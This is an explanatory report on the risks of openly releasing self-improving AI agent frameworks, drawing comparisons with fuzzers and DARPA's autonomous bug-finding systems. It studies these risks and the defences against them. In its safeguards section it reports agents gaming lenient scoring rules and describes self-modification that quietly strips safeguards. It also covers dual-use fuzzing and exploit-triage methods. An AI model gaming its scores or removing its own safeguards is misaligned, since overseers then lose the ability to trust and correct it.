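# Open release of automated bug-finding tools and self-improving AI agents: how such tools spread, and how to judge the next release

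## What is being released, and what would keep it contained

A self-improving agent framework is software in which an AI agent changes parts of itself, tests the changes and keeps those that work. Research groups have published several since 2025, and a team that has built a new one must decide whether to publish it too, and in what form. Researchers usually release their code openly, putting it online where anyone can copy, change and run it without asking. This lets other people check the results and build on them, but the team gives up control over who runs the code and how. Deleting the code later does little to restore that control, because forks (independent copies of the project) remain after the original is deleted.

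Deciding whether to release a self-improving agent is harder than for ordinary research code. The agent writes programs and runs them on somebody's computer, where a mistake can destroy files or run up a bill. As it gets better at programming, it will probably also get better at finding faults in other people's programs, which helps both the people who repair those faults and the people who want to break in.

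### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. Suppose an online shop accepts an order for minus one television and pays the customer the price of one. The missing check on the quantity is the vulnerability. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability, in this case the order form with "-1" typed into it.

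A fuzzer is a program that finds flaws in software by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for crashes. For example, the maker of a photo viewer can leave a fuzzer running overnight to feed the viewer millions of slightly damaged pictures, and in the morning check the few that crashed it. Somebody still has to work out whether each crash matters and how to repair it. A cyber reasoning system does that work too, finding, confirming and repairing vulnerabilities without human help. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The system produces an input that triggers the fault, writes a patch, and rebuilds the program. It then checks whether the same input still triggers the fault and whether the program still passes its ordinary tests.

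On the AI side, the main term is "scaffold" (some developers say "harness"), which means the code around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. A language model alone turns text into more text. When an assistant books a dentist's appointment, the scaffold fetches the calendar, the model picks a free afternoon, and the scaffold enters the appointment. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and Σ is the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The paper defines an agent as self-improving when signals from its own runs lead to a lasting change in θ or Σ. A chatbot that remembers a conversation only until it ends does not meet this definition, because the change does not last.

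One example of a self-improving framework is the programming agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which modifies its own tools, tests the new version of itself on practice problems, and then makes further changes. It began with a tool that could only view or replace whole files, and wrote one that could view chosen lines and replace a single passage. After 80 rounds of such changes, its score on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. The model itself did not change, so the whole gain came from Σ.

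### What a release can contain

"Publishing the framework" can mean releasing any or all of its scaffold code, model weights, test tasks, results, and packages that make the rest easy to install, and each carries a different risk.

The public *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository is a typical case. It contains the code for the starting agent and the loop that modifies it, the prompts and tools, the scripts that run the tests, and logs from the experiments. It doesn't include a model, so users need their own accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to models over the internet. They also need their own computer with Docker, a common program for running software in isolated containers, and they download the SWE-bench tasks from another group's repository.

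The most important thing missing from the release is the model. A company that sells access to a model can refuse a customer or close an account. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so the user needs only hardware. If a framework retrains its model and its developers release the resulting weights, users no longer have to get a model from a provider that could refuse them. Zhang and colleagues left retraining to future work.

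How well a published scaffold performs also depends on the model it runs on. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had scored 50% and swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model from the same company. It scored 59.5%, while the unimproved starting agent scored 19% with the same model. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the gap was smaller, 33% against 23%. Developers can therefore measure what their scaffold does today and still not know what it will do with next year's model.

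Computing power, once a real obstacle, is becoming a weak one. One *Darwin Gödel Machine* run took about two weeks and cost a substantial amount in model access. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an independent researcher's system that worked on fourteen research problems in six days for about $180 of model use. The comparison somewhat overstates the fall in cost, because nearly all of the $180 went on searching for solutions and very little on changing the agent. The system put only one change through its own acceptance test. Evaluating that change cost $8.22, and the test rejected it because it doubled the running cost. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet of the system improving itself on these problems, but a hobbyist can now afford to try.

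Test tasks are mostly harmless, but they determine what the agent gets better at. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same loop could target safety or transparency if the tests rewarded those. It could equally target anything else a program can score.

Results need separate treatment, especially a list of unfixed flaws, which endangers particular people from the day it appears. Authors can publish a tool and withhold its findings. Chin and colleagues published their bug-finding platform but used coordinated disclosure for the ten flaws it had found. They reported the flaws privately to the maintainers of the affected software, and they withhold the details of each until thirty days after a fix is available. When they wrote, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed a fourth, and not yet answered on the other six.

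How a tool is packaged affects who can use it. Between 2023 and 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran a competition for cyber reasoning systems, and all seven finalist teams published their code. More than half a year later, Chin and colleagues found that hardly anyone outside the original teams could use it. The winning system, ATLANTIS, needed more than twenty rented machines in a cloud environment that no longer existed. Chin and colleagues repackaged three of its components in a little over eight person-days and ran them on one machine, with a model budget of $50 per target. This set-up found the ten flaws. Code that is hard to run clearly keeps casual users away, but it would delay a competent and motivated group by weeks at most, even considering that Chin and colleagues first had to understand how ATLANTIS worked internally.

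### Three kinds of uncontained use

Uncontained use means running a tool without the isolation, authorisation or supervision its developers assumed. It covers hostile use, careless use, and use that unintentionally burdens third parties, and these call for different remedies.

A hostile user runs the tool against systems without their owners' consent and will remove any safeguard that gets in the way. Only what the release leaves out, or what remains expensive to get elsewhere, will slow that user down.

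Careless users mean no harm but skip the precautions. The clearest example so far is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act on its owner's email, calendar and files. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study by Censys, a company that scans the public internet, found that the number of visible installations rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week in January 2026. By default, the software accepts connections only from the owner's machine, and its developers recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Thousands of people exposed it directly to the internet anyway. Most of those installations still required an access token, so strangers who found them could not automatically get in. Censys could count only the exposed machines, so the share of owners who kept the default setting is unknown.

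OpenClaw's isolation was weaker from the start. According to its *Sandboxing* page, a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach) is optional, and without one the agent's tools run directly on the user's machine. *MATRA* (2026), a study of possible attacks on such agents, reports that the sandbox is off by default.

The clearest example of the burden on third parties is curl, a program for transferring data that is part of phones, cars and televisions, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about the problem publicly. During 2025 people sent the project so many AI-written reports of imaginary flaws that fewer than one in twenty reports described a real vulnerability, and at the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for them. The reports then improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026)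 that by April the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15 or 16 per cent, and about twice as many reports were coming in as the year before. In a later post, *The pressure*, he wrote that more than one was arriving each day. Someone has to verify each report and, if the flaw is real, write the patch and the public explanation. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on this.

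The senders may all have meant well. They found real bugs, none rated above medium severity in recent years, and fixing them improved curl. But the work fell on a few maintainers who had never chosen to run the tools. Chin and colleagues reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to a project, and that kind of supervision is lost when a bug finder reaches thousands of users. Stenberg also expects attackers to run the same tools and find the same flaws before overloaded projects can fix them, so the burden on maintainers makes hostile use easier.

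### Safeguards that travel with the code, and those that do not

Some safeguards, such as default isolation and a spending limit, still apply when a stranger downloads the release and runs it unchanged. Ganesan's design has several of these safeguards. Each agent works in a fresh sandbox, with the network off unless its task is to read catalogues and literature. Once a run has spent its allowance, which is $4 unless the operator changes it, it ends at the next model call. The agent cannot write to the part of the program that holds the scoring, the budget and the rules.

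Other safeguards depend on the researchers and can't be released with the code. Zhang and colleagues monitored their agents' performance and code changes, and never used the resulting agents for real development work. For the release, they planned default sandboxing and meant to leave out any component that grants elevated access to the system. The repository does use Docker, but in place of the researchers' monitoring, users get a notice that the generated code "may still behave destructively" and that by using the repository they "acknowledge and accept these risks". Any other framework whose developers relied on monitoring it would also lose that safeguard when published. *Hyperagents* (2026), from a partly overlapping group, reports human oversight throughout all experiments, which would not be part of a download.

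In Ganesan's account, the operator's monitoring contributed quite a lot. The agents gamed lenient scoring rules four times, and the operator had to repair the rules. In one of the three fully autonomous runs, the scoring would have counted a better solution as a worse one, and none of the automatic checks detected the error. Someone who installed such a framework would get the automatic checks but not an operator to monitor the agents.

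A licence clause does even less for containment. HyperAgents is licensed for non-commercial use only, but a hobbyist can comply with that term while running it with no isolation, and a criminal will ignore it. Rules that depend on honesty have also worked poorly at curl. LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, reported that Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the sender had used AI. People answered truthfully for three or four reports and then stopped admitting that they had used it.

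Even a safeguard that comes with the software may not stay in place. Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, asks for approval before running certain dangerous commands, but users can turn those prompts off. Nous Research's *Security* page describes a short list of catastrophic commands that the agent refuses whatever the user's settings. Any spending limit the user has declared for an outside service also still applies when the prompts are off. In an open release, though, anyone able to edit the source code can delete the built-in refusals too. Built-in safeguards therefore mainly protect against carelessness, and the exposed OpenClaw installations suggest that they do not fully prevent even that.

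In a self-improving framework, the agent itself might also remove a safeguard. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines safeguards that disappear during self-modification without the acceptance test detecting the loss. For example, if two safeguards cover the same danger, removing one changes nothing that a test of behaviour can detect. One answer is to keep the safeguards where the agent cannot write, as Ganesan does. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), Soni proposes a fixed set of machine-checked conditions that every new version must meet. He objects that safety claims in this field are nearly always self-graded, sometimes with only "a promise in a README", and reports that six core conditions held unchanged through six further releases of his own system. He wrote the conditions and ran the checks himself, so his results are also self-graded, but he has published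 the suite and anyone can rerun it.

### Why bug-finding tools are the comparison

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper dates from May 2025, so there has been little time for a record of misuse to build up. Bug-finding tools do have such a record, since people have been watching what follows their release for decades. These tools run largely by themselves, and the same discovery helps both the person repairing a program and the person attacking it. Stenberg passes on a suggestion, without endorsing it, that the surge in AI-found flaws will level off within a few years, as happened with fuzzing. The comparison with fuzzing may fail because a fuzzer does not rewrite itself, and its power does not jump whenever another company releases a stronger model.

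A team considering whether to release a framework does best to start with the record of who took up earlier tools and what they did with them. It should then examine the framework itself, because how far that record applies depends on what the agent can change and which safeguards it cannot reach. Only then can the team estimate the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what would have happened without it. The team should base the form of release on that estimate, choosing from a range that runs from full publication to gated access, where it supplies the tool only to users it has checked or only as a hosted service. The chosen form must also comply with the laws and professional norms that apply to it.

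## Fuzzers: who adopted them and under what safeguards

Fuzzers have been publicly available since about 1990. The early ones fed random characters to a program to see if it crashed. Modern ones also measure what each input does inside the program, which made them useful to browser makers, security companies and, probably, attackers.

### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of a program each input reaches, and builds its next inputs from the ones that reached somewhere new. To make this possible, the user first compiles the program with a tool that adds small markers throughout the code. The best-known fuzzer of this type is AFL, by Michal Zalewski, then an engineer at Google. Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, its manual, describes a loop that runs roughly like this:

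1. The user supplies one or more small sample files, the seed inputs, and the fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. The fuzzer takes a file from the queue and trims it as far as it can without changing how the program behaves.
3. It makes many mutated copies, for example by changing single bytes or joining pieces of two files.
4. It runs the program on each copy and records the code that the program passed through.
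5. It adds any copy that reached new code to the queue and discards most of the others. It saves those that made the program crash or hang in a separate folder.
6. It goes back to step 2, until the user stops it.

Somebody then has to triage the crashes by working out which share a cause and which matter. AFL helps by grouping crashes according to the path the program took. It can also vary a crashing input in ways that still crash the program, to show how much control an attacker would have over the memory address involved. Maintainers can use this information to decide what to fix first, and exploit writers need it too.

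Coverage feedback matters because blind guessing rarely gets past a program's first checks. Suppose a program rejects every file that does not begin with the four letters PLAN. Each letter occupies one byte, which can hold 256 values, so a blind fuzzer gets all four right about once in 4.3 billion tries. At a thousand tries a second, that takes around 50 days. Now suppose the program checks the letters one at a time and the fuzzer records how much code each file reaches. A file that begins with P reaches slightly more code, so the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. If it changes one byte per try, it needs at most about 1,000 tries for each letter and 4,000 for the word, which takes about four seconds.

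Zalewski tried something similar on a real program in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it test a program that expects JPEG pictures. AFL has no built-in knowledge of the JPEG format, but after about six hours on an eight-core machine it had produced a valid picture, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. But the method fails when a program compares a long password in a single step, because a nearly correct guess reaches no more code than a completely wrong one.

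### The releases and their users

The idea for the first fuzzer came during a thunderstorm, when one of its developers was working from home and noise on the telephone line kept crashing ordinary programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So then deliberately sent random characters to 88 standard programs on seven versions of UNIX, as they report in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989, published in print in 1990). On nearly every version, between a quarter and a third of the programs they tested crashed or hung. They made their tools, bug reports and fixes available to other people working on such systems. The connection to attacks was already clear, since one of the bugs came from the same programming habit that the Internet worm of 1988 had exploited.

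Publishing the tool did not get rid of the bugs. Miller's group repeated the test in 1995 and again for *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021). In the latest round, 12% of the programs failed on Linux, 15% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD, from the same kinds of mistake as before. Wilson (2021), reviewing the paper, calls this little improvement. That seems harsh because the failure rates had roughly halved, but this many standard programs should not still be failing a test from a 1980s class exercise.

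AFL made coverage-guided fuzzing easy for everybody when it appeared in 2013, but at least one expert already had a version of the technique. According to AFL's *Historical Notes*, the idea of using coverage came chiefly from experiments that the security researcher Tavis Ormandy ran in 2007, which found a good number of vulnerabilities. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) attributes the popularity of fuzzing to its simple concept, the little effort needed to start, and its long record of finding real vulnerabilities.

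AFL's users ranged from large companies to individuals. Google's Chromium browser project keeps a copy of AFL in its source code. The Fuzzing Project, an independent effort to test free software, ran AFL on the image program ImageMagick and published two flaws with links to their fixes. Ivan Fratric of Google adapted AFL for Windows, and the security company Check Point Research used his version to find more than 50 new vulnerabilities in Adobe Reader in 50 days. Adobe keeps Reader's source code secret, but that gave only limited protection.

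According to AFL's *ChangeLog*, Zalewski's last release with functional changes came out in November 2017. Google made the repository read-only in March 2024, which hardly mattered by then because others had copied and built on the code. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, counted 650 forks in March 2025. The most important successor, AFL++, began in 2019 and is still under development. Android's source code includes AFL++, and Fedora's *american-fuzzy-lop* package now installs it instead of AFL. These copies would also have survived an attempt to withdraw AFL, though nobody was making one.

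Google published two more fuzzers in 2015. LibFuzzer tests one component at a time and needs a fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's input to the component. Syzkaller tests the kernel, the core of an operating system, by generating sequences of the requests that programs make to it.

In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects. After five months it had 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). In 2019 Google open-sourced ClusterFuzz, the system that distributes this work across thousands of machines. By May 2025 the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. A later GitHub post, *Bugs that survive the heat of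 continuous fuzzing*, puts the number of projects above 1,300. DARPA's second competition for cyber reasoning systems based every task in its final on OSS-Fuzz (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

OSS-Fuzz was limited mainly by a shortage of people to write fuzz targets, and in August 2023 Google started using language models to write them. It published the resulting framework, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, in January 2024, according to SC Media. By November 2024, the model-written targets had reached 370,000 lines of code that no earlier target had covered, in 272 projects, and had found 26 vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2024) reported that one, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. Google said this vulnerability "wouldn't have been discoverable with existing fuzz targets written by humans."

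### Where the safeguards sat

Under Google's *Bug disclosure guidelines*, OSS-Fuzz privately reports each bug it finds to the project and makes it public after 90 days, or when a fix comes out if that is sooner. A project that has scheduled a fix can get up to 14 more days. Google also chooses which projects to accept and pays for contributions. Its *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* offer up to $11,337 for adding a new kind of error detector that finds at least two real vulnerabilities.

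None of this applies to someone who runs AFL at home. The manual's section on risks covers the user's own hardware, such as overheating processors and worn-out disks. The manual has no rule for reporting vulnerabilities. The Fuzzing Project linked to fixes voluntarily.

| Tool | Public since | Safeguard on what it finds | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's fuzz | about 1990 | Bug reports with fixes, for the study's own finds | The researchers |
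| AFL and AFL++ | 2013 and 2019 | None built in | Each user, voluntarily |
| libFuzzer | 2015 | None built in | Each user, voluntarily |
| syzkaller | 2015 | None built in; Google's own service for Linux posts crashes on public mailing lists | Google, for its own runs |
| OSS-Fuzz | 2016 | Private report, publication after 90 days or a fix | Google |
| ClusterFuzz | 2019 | None on what a private copy finds | Whoever runs the copy |
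| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 2024 | OSS-Fuzz's rule for Google's own finds; a model provider can also refuse a user | Google and the model provider |

Google's safeguards therefore apply only to the OSS-Fuzz service, and anyone can use the underlying tools for free without them. Google recommends that projects that don't qualify for OSS-Fuzz, such as closed-source ones, run ClusterFuzz themselves. This makes sense for a company that wants to keep its bugs private, but an exploit seller can run ClusterFuzz too.

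OSS-Fuzz also publishes statistics that could help an attacker pick a neglected project. GitHub's researcher found and reported 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework that many Linux desktops use, and used these statistics to explain why the flaws had survived. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two fuzz targets, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and those two reached about 19% of GStreamer's code.

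### Evidence of use by attackers

Attackers very probably use public fuzzers, since the tools are free and they work. But there is little public evidence of this, and nearly all of it is indirect.

The best view of the exploit trade comes from the leaked internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments and was hacked in 2015. Its tools could exploit seven vulnerabilities that the software makers didn't know about, according to eWeek's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research*. Tsyrklevich (2015) used the leaked correspondence to identify the company's suppliers. One of them, the freelancer Vitaliy Toropov, had reported dozens of bugs, mostly in browser components, to public reward programmes since 2011. In October 2013 he offered to sell exploits to Hacking Team. His public reports fell steeply towards the end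 of that year.

Toropov's case shows that one person used the same skills to supply both sides. It does not show whether he found his bugs with a fuzzer, and sales records seldom include this because buyers care whether the exploit works.

There is even less evidence on state groups. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a paper with a co-author from the US Navy, describes an assembly-line process for teams that look for vulnerabilities, and lists fuzzing among the techniques researchers have proposed to help. This shows that people in government service have studied how to find flaws at scale, but it is not evidence that a state used AFL to break into anything.

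Some defenders assume that attackers use fuzzers. *Automatically Locating ARM Instructions Deviation between Real Devices and CPU Emulators* (2021) tests a way to make released programs hard to fuzz, by adding instructions that work on a real processor but fail in the emulator that a fuzzer needs when it has no source code. On three image libraries, the fuzzer gained no new coverage of the protected versions in 24 hours. *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (2024) describes such defences as widespread. These defences have not identified any attackers who fuzz, so they are evidence only of what defenders expect.

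Hostile fuzzing is hard to detect because attackers run it on their own computers, against their own copies of the software. The victim has nothing to detect until someone uses the finished exploit, and by then a flaw found by a fuzzer looks just like one found by reading the code. Check Point announced the 50 flaws it found in Adobe Reader, but a team that wanted to sell them could have done the same work and said nothing. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that hostile use is rare, and a team planning a release shouldn't rely on it.

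### The exponential cost of new flaws

If attackers and defenders have the same fuzzer, the effect of extra computing power matters a lot. Böhme and Falk (2020) found in *Fuzzing* that finding known flaws faster takes little extra computing power, but the amount needed to find new ones rises very quickly.

Let *p* be the chance that a single random input triggers a particular flaw. The chance of finding the flaw within *n* inputs is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As long as that chance is small, doubling *n* roughly doubles it. Twice as many machines will find the same flaws in half the time.

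The expected number of different flaws found is the sum of these chances over all the flaws in the program, so it depends on how rare the flaws are. A program typically has a few flaws that are easy to trigger and a long tail of rarer ones. Suppose a machine runs a million inputs a day, and each input has a one in a million chance of triggering the first flaw, one in two million for the second, one in four million for the third, and so on. One machine takes a day, on average, to find the first flaw. Finding each further flaw in the same time takes twice as many machines, so the second takes two, the third takes four, and the eleventh takes 1,024.

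Böhme and Falk tested this on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. For a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, they calculate that 512 machines would cut the average time to find the same vulnerabilities from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. Each doubling of machines uncovered about the same number of additional vulnerabilities.

The researchers estimated times for 512 machines by dividing the times from ordinary runs by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines share everything they learn without overhead. Real fuzzing should scale worse than this, so their estimate of the machines needed to find new flaws is, if anything, too low. In one exception, coverage of libxml2, a library for reading structured text, climbed unexpectedly after levelling off, and a three-month run showed two separate phases of steady growth. A fuzzer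 that has stopped finding things may therefore find more later.

### What this means for defenders who fuzz first

In an example from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker with 250 million machines and the same fuzzer would find at most five more in a month. An attacker with 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding one.

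The 15% looks too low. If using a hundred times as many machines finds five more flaws, each doubling should find about three quarters of a flaw on average, so the chance of finding at least one should be closer to 50%. The broader point still holds, because hardly any attacker can outspend Google. An attacker with a hundredth of Google's machines is about a hundredth as likely to find each remaining flaw as Google would be if it repeated its own run.

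So defenders who fuzz first and fix the bugs they find are in a strong position against an attacker who runs the same tool later, but this depends on conditions that often don't hold.

A fuzzer helps defenders only if they run it on their code. Böhme and Falk note that most of the vulnerabilities in a program nobody has fuzzed can be found with relatively few resources, which is as true for an attacker as for the owner. GitHub's post shows how a library can be overlooked. OSS-Fuzz tested Poppler, which displays PDF files on Ubuntu, with 16 fuzz targets and about 60% coverage. But the document viewer that uses Poppler also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older file format that was not in the OSS-Fuzz build. GitHub's researchers found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre and showed that a victim only had to open a malicious file.

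The defender also needs a reason to keep fuzzing. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* treats fuzzing as an investment, weighing the cost of machines and bug handling against the cost of patching vulnerabilities later. On that calculation, a company stops when another month of fuzzing costs more than it saves, while an attacker stops when it costs more than an exploit is worth. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* says a set of exploits for breaking into an iPhone can be priced at $9 million, so an attacker may reasonably keep fuzzing the most valuable targets after the defender has stopped.

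### Whether AI changes the result

The computing power needed to find each new bug rises exponentially for a given fuzzer, but a better fuzzer can lower the amount needed. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners whom Böhme and Falk consulted, said that better ways of mutating inputs and using feedback can reduce it by orders of magnitude. AI has been making similar improvements since 2023.

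If Google was right that no existing fuzz target could have found the old OpenSSL flaw, then its *p* was zero for all of them, and adding machines would not have helped. A language model wrote a new target that could find the flaw with an ordinary amount of computing. FuzzingBrain, a team from the DARPA final, has since reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them found by auditing existing OSS-Fuzz targets. By repairing a broken target, the team found another OpenSSL flaw, a low-severity one that had been there for 25 years. OpenSSL is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, so neglected projects probably contain many more flaws.

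The rate at which OSS-Fuzz helps fix vulnerabilities hasn't slowed either. It had helped fix about 10,000 by August 2023, or roughly 125 a month since its launch, and it added about 140 a month from then until May 2025. The totals are rounded, and new projects and new code account for some of the increase, so the AI targets can't explain all of it. But an unchanged fuzzer running on unchanged code should be finding far fewer bugs by now.

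Stenberg relayed a suggestion that the surge of AI-found flaws will level off, as it did with fuzzing. Böhme and Falk's result supports that for any one tool. AISLE, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in the answer, argues that every new model exposes another layer of flaws that earlier tools could not reach. Both can be true if each new model produces a surge that then fades. A stream of better models would then produce repeated surges, and so might an agent that improves its own search methods.

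When a team publishes a better bug finder, new bugs become easy for attackers and defenders to find at the same time, and much depends on who finds them first. Google had been using language models in OSS-Fuzz for about five months before it published OSS-Fuzz-Gen. Whether or not Google intended it, this gave the projects it was already testing a head start.

The bottleneck now seems to be fixing bugs rather than finding them. In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits ran an AI-assisted bug hunt across 70 open-source codebases and reported 2,036 potential bugs, including some reports that reviewers later closed. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, and fixes for another 213 were waiting. The other 1,357 had no fix on the way. Some of those were false alarms, but an attacker with a similar tool could also find the real flaws and exploit them until someone fixes them.

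## Autonomous bug finders from the DARPA competitions

Cyber reasoning systems find bugs and write repairs for them, so they should help with the backlog of unfixed bugs. DARPA has run two competitions for these systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025). All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge published their systems, but few people could run them until somebody repackaged the code.

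### How a cyber reasoning system works

Suppose a photo viewer reserves memory for rows of 1,000 pixels, but copies in as many pixels as the file claims to have. A file that claims 5,000 will overwrite whatever sits next to the row in memory. A cyber reasoning system would deal with this flaw in four stages:

1. **Discovery.** Fuzzers run the viewer on generated files, while a language model reads the code for suspicious places, such as a copy with no length check.
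2. **Proof.** The system makes a file with an oversized row and opens it in the viewer. If the viewer crashes, the file is a "proof of vulnerability".
3. **Patch.** A model receives the crash record and the surrounding code and writes a repair, in this case a check that the row fits.
4. **Test.** The system rebuilds the viewer, confirms that the file no longer crashes it, and runs the viewer's ordinary tests.

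The fuzzers and the model also use each other's output. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the AI Cyber Challenge final from the organisers' records, describe systems that give the model's failed attempts to the fuzzer as starting files. In several systems, the model also receives information about which code the fuzzer cannot reach.

The last stage can let a bad repair through. For example, a patch might stop the crash by making the viewer reject every photo wider than 1,000 pixels. The viewer could then no longer open panoramas, but the patch would still pass if the tests included no wide photos. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that researchers checked 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong despite passing every automated check.

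### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In the first competition, the systems attacked and defended compiled programs that the organisers had written for a special operating system. They had to produce both patches and working exploits against their opponents. The second competition used real software and, in place of an exploit, required only an input that causes a fault such as a crash. Such an input gives an exploit writer a good start but doesn't by itself give an attacker access to a system.

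The winner, Mayhem, became a commercial product of ForAllSecure, with the US defence department among its customers. Shellphish, a team of PhD students, came third with Mechanical Phish and published many of its components in August 2016. Help Net Security's *Open sourced* called the release "both incomplete and jumbled".

Shellphish's own guide, *The Mechanical Phish*, warns that the system "might not install without extreme effort". It says that documentation is missing, that some links lead to the team's internal machines, and that a ready-built container would be nice to have. The team members were students with degrees to finish, so they had little time to help users. Some of their work was still useful without the full system. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, the team's preparation dramatically improved angr, an open-source framework for analysing compiled programs.

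### The AI Cyber Challenge

Forty-two teams entered the second competition, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on 53 projects derived from real open-source software in C and Java. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others covered only a recent change to one.

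The scoring favoured repairs, with up to 6 points for a patch and up to 2 for a proof. Both lost value as the deadline approached. Teams could earn more points by correctly matching proofs, patches and outside bug reports that concerned the same flaw. The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs, so a repair that blocked only one crashing file was less likely to pass.

Wrong answers lowered a team's score, but not by much. If *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate, the organisers multiplied its score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. Maintainers would be much less forgiving if half the reports were wrong. The penalty still decided second place, because Theori's system would have beaten Trail of Bits' without it.

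DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws. The table combines the scores from Zhang and colleagues with spending figures from Trail of Bits (2025). The last column, based on Chin and colleagues, shows which systems their teams had adapted to run on one machine.

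| System | Team | Score | Spending in the final | Team's own local version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLANTIS | Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | None |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | Standalone version |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | Standalone version |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | Standalone version |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | Set-up guide |
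| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | None |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,200 | None |

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. The spending in the table totals about $355,000, or nearly $1,000 per team per project, so a "task" must be much smaller than searching a whole project. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 per flaw. That probably overstates the cost in ordinary use, because seven teams searched for the same flaws and some of their systems broke down partway through.

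The scores partly measure reliability, since ATLANTIS built most of its lead after Buttercup and RoboDuck had stopped working. Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary fuzzers running in parallel could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. When they gave the crashing inputs to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, it correctly patched 33 flaws for about $120 in model costs. The full systems did more, including finding 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed. But an estimate of what their release gave attackers should exclude what fuzzers and coding agents could already do.

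The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27 and describes how the security firm Ada Logics reproduced each one before anyone reported it to a project. Some turned out not to matter for security. For example, the Apache POI project, which maintains a library for reading office documents, tells users to expect any kind of error when the library processes a file, so it does not count such errors as vulnerabilities.

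### Published, but hard to use

DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems under recognised open-source licences. Four did so on the day of the results, and the rest followed. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* links to all seven systems, the challenges and the competition's infrastructure. DARPA and its partner agency, ARPA-H, also offered $200,000 per team, $1.4 million in total, for using the technology in critical software.

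Chin and colleagues, who judged the systems largely unusable outside their original teams, give three reasons:

- **Duplicated infrastructure.** Every team had built its own machinery for starting containers, passing files around and tracking spending on models. Each therefore has to keep its own version working whenever a cloud or model provider changes something.
- **Cloud lock-in.** Every system depended on the competition's defunct cloud environment. Besides its twenty-odd machines, ATLANTIS needed 42 tebibytes of storage, and it called the cloud provider's software directly to add machines.
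- **Monolithic design.** No system let outsiders take out one part. A researcher who wanted ATLANTIS's fuzzer and Buttercup's patch writer would have had to rebuild one inside the other.

Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* announced a version of Buttercup for a typical laptop with 8 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, with a spending limit that users can set. It finds and patches a sample flaw in under ten minutes, so "largely unusable" is too strong for Buttercup. However, the versions that competed depend on infrastructure that no longer exists, and Trail of Bits does not maintain them.

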